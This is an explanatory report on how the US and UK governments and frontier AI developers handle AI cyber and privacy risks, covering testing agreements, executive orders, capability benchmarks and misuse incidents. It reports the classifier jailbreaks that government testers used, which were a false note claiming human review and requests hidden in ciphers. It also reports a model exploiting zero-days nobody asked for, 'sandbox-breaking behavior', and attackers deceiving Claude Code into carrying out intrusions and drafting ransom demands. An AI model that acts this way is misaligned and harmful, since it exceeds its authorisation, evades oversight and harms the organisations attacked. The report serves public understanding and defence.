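# How governments and AI developers work together on the cybersecurity and data privacy risks of frontier AI

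## What is at risk, and who are the parties?

A small number of mostly American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, build frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. These models read and write software well enough to find security flaws in it, and in ordinary use they take in large amounts of personal, commercial and official information. Governments worry about both, and so far they have mostly worked with the companies instead of licensing or banning the models. Government staff test models before public release, the two sides exchange warnings about attackers, companies hold back or stagger risky releases, and contracts govern the handling of official data.

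AI poses at least four kinds of security risk, and a measure that reduces one may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

### Four risks

Someone can use a model to attack other people's computers. Nearly all software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone do what the owner did not intend, such as open a patient's file without a password. To take advantage of a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a series of steps. Writing one has traditionally taken skill that few people have. An attacker without that skill could give a hospital's booking software to a capable model and ask it to find a flaw and write the exploit. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public for fear of this kind of use, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

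The model itself is also worth stealing. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, that determine how the model responds to what people type. The weights are stored in files, which an employee with the right access could copy and sell. The buyer could then run the model without the developer's permission or servers. In 2023, US officials including Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, as the research organisation GovAI noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

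The information that users give a model is also at risk. For example, a benefits officer might paste a claimant's medical letter into a chat window and ask for a summary. The developer stores the exchange, and a year later an intruder gains access to it. This is a conventional data breach and does not involve a fault in the model, but the stored data can include anything users chose to ask about.

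Finally, a model can expose personal data that no user entered. It may have learned a private address from its training text, or it may infer personal details, for example when a stalker pastes in twenty anonymous posts and asks which town their author lives in. President Biden warned in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) that AI makes it easier to infer sensitive facts about a person's identity, whereabouts and habits, and to trace supposedly anonymous records back to someone.

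If a developer deleted every prompt as soon as it had answered it, this would protect the benefits claimant considerably but would not protect the author of the anonymous posts. The developer would also lose the records in which it might have noticed the hospital burglar.

### What happens to a prompt

Most people use a frontier model as a hosted service. The weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send text to those computers. Suppose an engineer at a water company asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to look for flaws in the software that runs a pumping station. Her prompt (the text she types and any files she attaches) goes to the developer's servers, which apply safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. One safeguard is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies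 as dangerous. If the prompt passes, the model either answers or refuses, since it has been trained to turn down certain requests. A classifier also checks the answer, and the text goes back to the engineer. Over days and weeks, the developer also monitors accounts for signs of misuse and can close them.

The difficulty is easy to see. The engineer's request and a saboteur's could be the same, word for word.

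Anthropic says it may keep a copy of an exchange partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone rewords a harmful request hundreds of times in the hope that one version will get past the safeguards. By default, none of the company's staff can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. For business customers of its most capable models, Anthropic deletes the copy after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

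Some customers have a stricter contract term called zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on all of these customers' traffic, so zero retention does not mean that prompts go uninspected.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. British and American government testers found that they could get past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both methods and the repairs that followed.

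Some of that work was pre-release testing, in which a government or other outside body examines a model before its general release. Testing at this stage lets the developer change the safeguards before other outsiders start probing them. A later review can find the same flaws, but people will already be using the model. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving British testers access, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

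The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on whatever machine they choose. This can improve privacy, since the claimant's medical letter need never leave the benefits office. But the developer can no longer run its classifier, log use or close accounts. Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it. Theft of a model's weights has much the same effect as publication, except that only the thief and the thief's customers gain access. A government can test an open-weight model without anyone's consent. US officials have tested several Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both of which appear in a list of assessments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If officials ask for a fix, however, they cannot expect it to reach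 every copy.

### What each side has

Developers have the models, including versions with the safeguards removed, along with prototypes of new safeguards and logs of who asked for what. They also employ the engineers who can change any of it. Outsiders see almost none of this unless a company grants access. Anthropic gave government testers models at several levels of protection, so they could develop an attack on an undefended model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. It also showed them the classifier's scores, so they could adjust an attack as they went.

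Governments know things about attackers that companies have no lawful way of finding out. Their intelligence agencies follow foreign hacking units for years, and much of what they learn is classified. Secrecy also makes it hard for companies to judge which of a model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, and now runs it on Claude's traffic.

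Governments can also prosecute intruders, order their own agencies to repair their systems and, where a statute allows it, compel companies to report. Because they have their own networks to defend, they are also customers for the models they are testing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that when companies send model details and threat data to federal agencies, the pooled data itself becomes a target.

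Four agencies do most of the work on the government side:

- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's testing body and the industry's main point of contact in Washington. It sits within NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of what their models can do. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs.
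- **AISI**, the AI Security Institute, is the British counterpart. The AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. The Star describes it as larger and better funded than CAISI, and as the only non-American government body that received Mythos for safety testing in April 2026.
- **CISA**, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, protects the networks of US civilian agencies and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, to prepare for attacks, a division of labour that CISA (2025) sets out in its strategic plan. Its budget is under pressure. In June 2026 a House committee proposed to trim it while telling the agency to sustain or expand nearly everything it does, according to FDD's *5 Reasons Why CISA Is Indispensable to America’s Cyber Defense* (2026), from a Washington think tank.
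- **The NSA** intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive systems. Its specialists in AI security aim to keep AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", in the words of the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 the agency also decides which models count as covered frontier models, those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the government.

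### From safety to security

The American arrangements began on 21 July 2023, when President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to make voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards. They also agreed to guard unreleased weights against intruders and disloyal staff, and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They promised only to "prioritize" research on protecting privacy, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) does not limit what a company may do with its users' prompts.

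Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 signatories scored zero.

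That zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their most valuable files. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so they had little to guard. The more damaging finding is that the White House created no mechanism for checking whether any signatory had acted.

Three months later, Biden introduced legal requirements. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their weights, and the results of red-teaming, which means attacking a system in a structured way to find its flaws. The red-teaming had to include tests of whether a model could discover vulnerabilities and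 develop exploits. Until officials settled on a better definition, the requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A separate rule covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in about eleven and a half days. Safeguards did not exempt a model, because the order classed models by what they could do without them. This was sensible, since jailbreaks can bypass safeguards and thieves who steal a model's weights can remove them.

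President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Three days later he told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the law firm McDermott describes this as one of a series of deregulatory measures. Wang and colleagues point out that the promises of 2023 stayed in place, but nobody was assigned to check whether they were kept.

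On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, was unconvinced. He told Fortune (2025) that AI had well-established harms to do with bias, discrimination and privacy, and that it was unclear who would now deal with them.

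The United States followed in June 2025 by turning its AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

"Security" means different things to different parties. The Congressional Research Service uses it to mean protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks, and uses "safety" for matters such as building human values into a model. British ministers use "security" more broadly, to mean protecting the public from people who misuse AI, including fraudsters. The theft of a model is central only to the American definition, and neither definition has much to do with the benefits claimant's letter.

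The arrival of Mythos in April 2026 revived the White House's interest in testing. It "upended" the administration's calculations, as CIO Dive put it, and within two months Trump had signed an order of his own, though a voluntary one. The names have since changed again. By November 2026 the federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. CAISI is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties, as listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are nearly word for word those that Lutnick announced in 2025. They include testing for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons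 risks, but do not mention privacy.

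## How well can today's models break into computer systems?

In laboratory tests, the best models can find unknown flaws in carefully protected software and write working exploits for them without human help. They can also take over a small, poorly defended company network from start to finish. The published tests don't include staff defending the network, so it is much less clear how the models would do against a large network with alert staff.

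Most of the recent evidence concerns two families of models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, followed by Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. Fable is the same underlying model with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI released a rival model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

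Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure everything it can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Safeguards make a large difference. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time and Fable 5 never did, according to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*. Most of the scores below therefore show what a model could do for an approved customer, someone who had stolen its weights, or someone with a very good jailbreak, and an ordinary user would get much less help.

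### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a program that has a weakness. The model must exploit the weakness to read the flag, so success is easy to check. AISI, the British testing body, grades its narrow capture-the-flag tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of these tasks. The easiest 18 would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, which limited how long it could work.

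Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Developers' tests have become outdated just as quickly. Anthropic began its cyber testing in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired its own set because models had become too good at it.

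Solving a capture-the-flag exercise shows that a model has a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code, but it shows little about whether the model could break into a defended network. The exercise is built to contain a weakness, nobody is trying to stop the model, and the task ends when it finds the flag. A real intruder has to link many such steps, and one of them may have no solution.

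### Simulated networks

A cyber range, a simulated network that experts build as a target, tests whether a model can link the steps of an attack. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines across four network sections. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models get ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

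The table combines AISI's April results with those in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment last updated in August.

| Model | Released | Average steps, of 32 | Full takeovers, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
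| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | by August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

A later version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not launched as a new model, took over the network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute concluded that capability can jump without a new release.

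These results are impressive, but the target was easy. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a route to full control exists. UK AISI and CAISI judged that even Kimi K3's single success showed it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone has given it access. Many real organisations have systems like these. But The Decoder noted that the April results do not show whether Mythos Preview could breach a well-defended system.

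One of the few public measurements relevant to defended networks comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on small exercises in attacking networks and finding flaws. It succeeded 52% of the time on exercises in avoiding detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The whole set had only 22 challenges, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that models are improving much faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection.

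AISI also tracks how quickly models' cyber ability grows by measuring the length of the tasks they can complete, in terms of the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to gentic.news. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines, and The Decoder reported that they had saturated the test suite, which makes forecasting harder. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

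These figures all depend on how much the tester spends. The study behind the second estimate gave GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, and the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A full run on The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, and a foreign intelligence service could afford to spend more.

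### Unknown flaws in real software

The most demanding tests use real products with no planted weaknesses. Security specialists call a previously unknown flaw a zero-day because defenders have had no days to fix it.

OpenAI's specialists asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened with extra layers of defence. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (other AI workers it could direct). The specialists supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit for the browser, but the specialists then realised that their copy lacked some of the released version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the released version. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

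Based on this and other evidence, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Whether Astra meets the "many" requirement is a matter of judgement, since OpenAI has described its specialists' success against one browser and one operating system.

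Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about the same model. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a common database system and a mobile phone. Its success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, so the difficulty labels Irregular assigns in advance are only a rough guide. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

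Both accounts can be true, because the two teams chose different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections for its test, and acknowledged that its exploit would not be enough to compromise the browser in ordinary use. OpenAI reported an exploit that got through all the layers of protection. Both are withholding the details until the makers have fixed the flaws, which is responsible but means outsiders cannot tell which targets were tougher.

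Results on benchmarks built from known flaws are easier to compare, but a model may recall the answers from its training data. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can write exploits for 41 published flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI warned that memory may have inflated the result, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different old one. The company then built a version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, since the first counts the best results over five attempts. During the second test, Astra also used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges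 and gives no partial credit, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Anthropic's latest figures have a similar weakness, because some of the flaws tested may have appeared in the models' training text. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mozilla's results with its Firefox browser are harder to explain by memorization. Its engineers had been repairing the browser with successive Claude models all year, and each round left fewer and subtler flaws. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Mozilla's measures of discovery. The engineer who reported this works closely with Anthropic, and the company quoted him in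 its launch material.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat the developers' tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, notes that Anthropic bases some of its headline results on internal methods, large computing budgets or settings that ordinary customers cannot get, and that other developers do much the same.

A browser exploit is also only part of an intrusion. The attacker still has to reach a victim, move through the network and avoid notice for long enough to do damage. When a model succeeds against one product in a laboratory, it removes only the obstacle that used to be the most expensive to overcome.

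### The classified systems

At a Senate committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd.

An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder version twelve days later, confirming that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that the model had found vulnerabilities, some within hours. This did not mean that it could exploit them that quickly, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The agencies ran the test through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, SecurityWeek reported.

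The official's version is safer to rely on, because finding a flaw is not the same as breaking in and Warner was repeating what someone else had told him. Neither account gives the number of systems, the access Mythos had at the start or the severity of what it found. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so an outsider would first need a way in. They can also be old, and IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) treats the episode as a sign of how quickly AI can find flaws in ageing and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the NSA was already using Mythos to scan its own networks, so it evidently found the model useful.

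### Attacks that have already happened

Criminals and state hackers were using models for much of their work before Mythos existed. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and helped break into networks. It also chose which files to take and drafted ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. The criminal set the aims and gave Claude standing instructions on methods.

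Three months later Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from exploring the networks to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. They deceived Claude by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account.

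Amazon's threat intelligence team described a less autonomous case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills had broken into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attackers used commercial AI services to write their tools and attack plans, but ran the operation themselves. They got in through weak passwords on devices reachable from the internet, without exploiting any software flaw, and moved on when they met a properly defended network.

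The models in all three cases were weaker than today's, so the record is a poor guide to what an attacker could do now. It is also incomplete, because developers cannot see attacks that use downloaded open-weight models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed models that were four to seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks.

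CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by about eight months across all kinds of ability. AISI's estimate of five months for the same model covers only narrow cyber tasks, so the two do not conflict.

How capable Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appears depends heavily on the test. In July, its average on The Last Ones was about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's in February. It completed the range once, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But on ExploitBench it never produced an exploit that gave full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 can exploit weaknesses in a poorly maintained network, but is much worse at turning flaws in well-made software into working attacks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

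Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at their makers' prices. UK AISI treats open-weight models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. It does not assume that open-weight developers will match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If they match it at the recent pace, defenders will have had less than a year to prepare.

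### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair objection to the idea that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but a weak reason for comfort, since it means that two companies had such a model.

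Models may help attackers more than defenders, because a defender has to close every important hole and an attacker needs only one. Models make holes easier to find, and they help attackers with little skill, as in the break-ins that Amazon described. They also work quickly, and a hospital that installs updates once a month cannot keep up with an attacker who needs only a day to exploit a hole. OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that such models could "enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale", though it expects them to strengthen defence as well.

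Defenders also have advantages. They usually get the strongest models first, because developers restrict access, and they have the source code and know how their systems fit together. The supply of flaws in a given program may also be limited, which would fit Mozilla's experience of finding fewer and subtler ones. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* argues that defenders can "shape the battlefield", for instance by deciding what an intruder will find inside the network, but only if they keep up basic security and use AI themselves. If models remain mediocre at avoiding detection, defenders may quickly catch an intruder who gets in.

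Some evidence suggests that defenders are using their head start. Major organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos, according to *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026). Each disclosure lets users protect themselves, but attackers can also use it to target machines whose owners have not installed the fix.

The effect of these models on security probably depends on the defender. A browser maker with its own security team, early access to Mythos and automatic updates could well end up more secure. A water company running twenty-year-old control software gets little benefit from a model that can find flaws if the supplier no longer exists to fix them.

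## What have governments and developers agreed to?

Five leading American developers have agreed to let government staff test their models before release, and six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Anthropic has also promised to warn officials about serious misuse. These commitments are all voluntary, and no company has publicly accepted a penalty for breaking them. The White House has kept the most detailed set of terms secret.

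The table compares the main American arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Government access to models | What the public can see | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, August 2024 and May 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Before and after release, often with weaker safeguards or none | A short official notice; CAISI has stopped publishing its research | None announced |
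| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies, and developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The order, but not the tests or the threshold | None for declining |
| Anthropic's commitments, 30 June 2026 | Anthropic | Early access of unspecified length | The commitments | None stated |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Developers of closed models that choose to join | Up to 30 days, in high-security storage | Only what insiders have told reporters | Unknown |
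| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None | A two-page text and a list of deadlines | None; Trump calls it morally binding |

### CAISI's testing agreements

The AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. But they did not provide for public reporting on the testing, and other leading developers had no such agreement, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

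Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not explain what had changed.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they regularly give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

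CAISI can tell a company about a weakness, but the company decides what to do about it. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". If evaluators find a simple way past the safeguards three days before a launch, the company can postpone the launch or go ahead and fix the safeguards later. NIST announced no minimum testing period, no power to delay a release and no penalty for withholding a model from evaluators.

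Meta was notably absent from the companies, including OpenAI and Google, that submitted their models for government testing. In June 2026 the White House urged it to do the same, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The quotation in that title suggests that a deal was close. Meta has since attended a White House briefing on model reviews and signed the September accord, but neither is a testing agreement with CAISI.

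Outsiders now learn less about this work than they used to. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reports that by November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The centre also had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

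Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but outsiders will struggle to detect softened findings as long as the centre publishes nothing.

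### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump nearly signed a stricter order, a draft of which Politico published on 22 May 2026. It gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Senior aides then persuaded him that the administration could not delay indefinitely, and he approved a version that allowed 30 days. Little else of substance changed, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

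In Section 1 of the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work with industry. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting the government's military, intelligence and civilian systems, and directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also orders a clearinghouse to be set up to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

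Section 3 sets out the deal with developers. Officials had 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process to measure how well models can attack computer systems. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Developers learn the results "as appropriate", so a company that wants to know whether its unfinished model is over the threshold has to ask, and may have to show officials the model.

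Under Section 3(b), developers can voluntarily ask whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before those partners receive the model. WIRED describes this slightly inaccurately as 30 days before public release. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November.

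Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer that offered officials a long weekend would still be within the wording.

The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mainly protect the developer from the government, for example from an official who copies the weights or a contractor who talks to a rival. The order leaves the details to the framework and does not contain the word "privacy". This matters little for testing, which officials can do without customer data. But the order also encourages companies and agencies to share information about threats, and that information may concern real people.

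Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Under Section 5, nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so if an official leaked a developer's model, the developer would need to rely on a separate agreement or an existing law. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work.

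### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August officials briefed a slightly larger group, including Meta and Nvidia, on the finished version. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies present agreed to it.

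Officials also told them that the framework would stay private and that only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). But the administration planned a public event to promote it later that month, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

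Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relies on people whom officials briefed. According to them, the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A covered model must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either term, so two companies with equally capable models could reasonably disagree about whether to come forward. It is also unclear how these criteria relate to the secret threshold in the executive order, which depends only on cyber capabilities.

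The framework leaves out open-weight models, including many of those that worry Washington most. Nolan names models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The government can still test these models, but only once attackers can download them too.

During the review, the models are kept in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who has used them. Several parts of the administration participate, rather than a single agency. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The government then tests roughly what customers will get, but there is little time to change anything, and the company's own staff may already have been using the model for months. Nolan notes that earlier proposals for governing AI have often overlooked this internal use. It was a current concern in August because an unreleased OpenAI model had recently been involved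 in a break-in at another company.

One potentially important term is unclear from the published accounts. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, without saying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, who would have to use the model less while the government examined it. This would be a large concession, since leading developers use their newest models to write code and do research. The restriction could instead apply to government employees, which fits the executive order better because its conditions on insider risk and nondisclosure concern the government's access.

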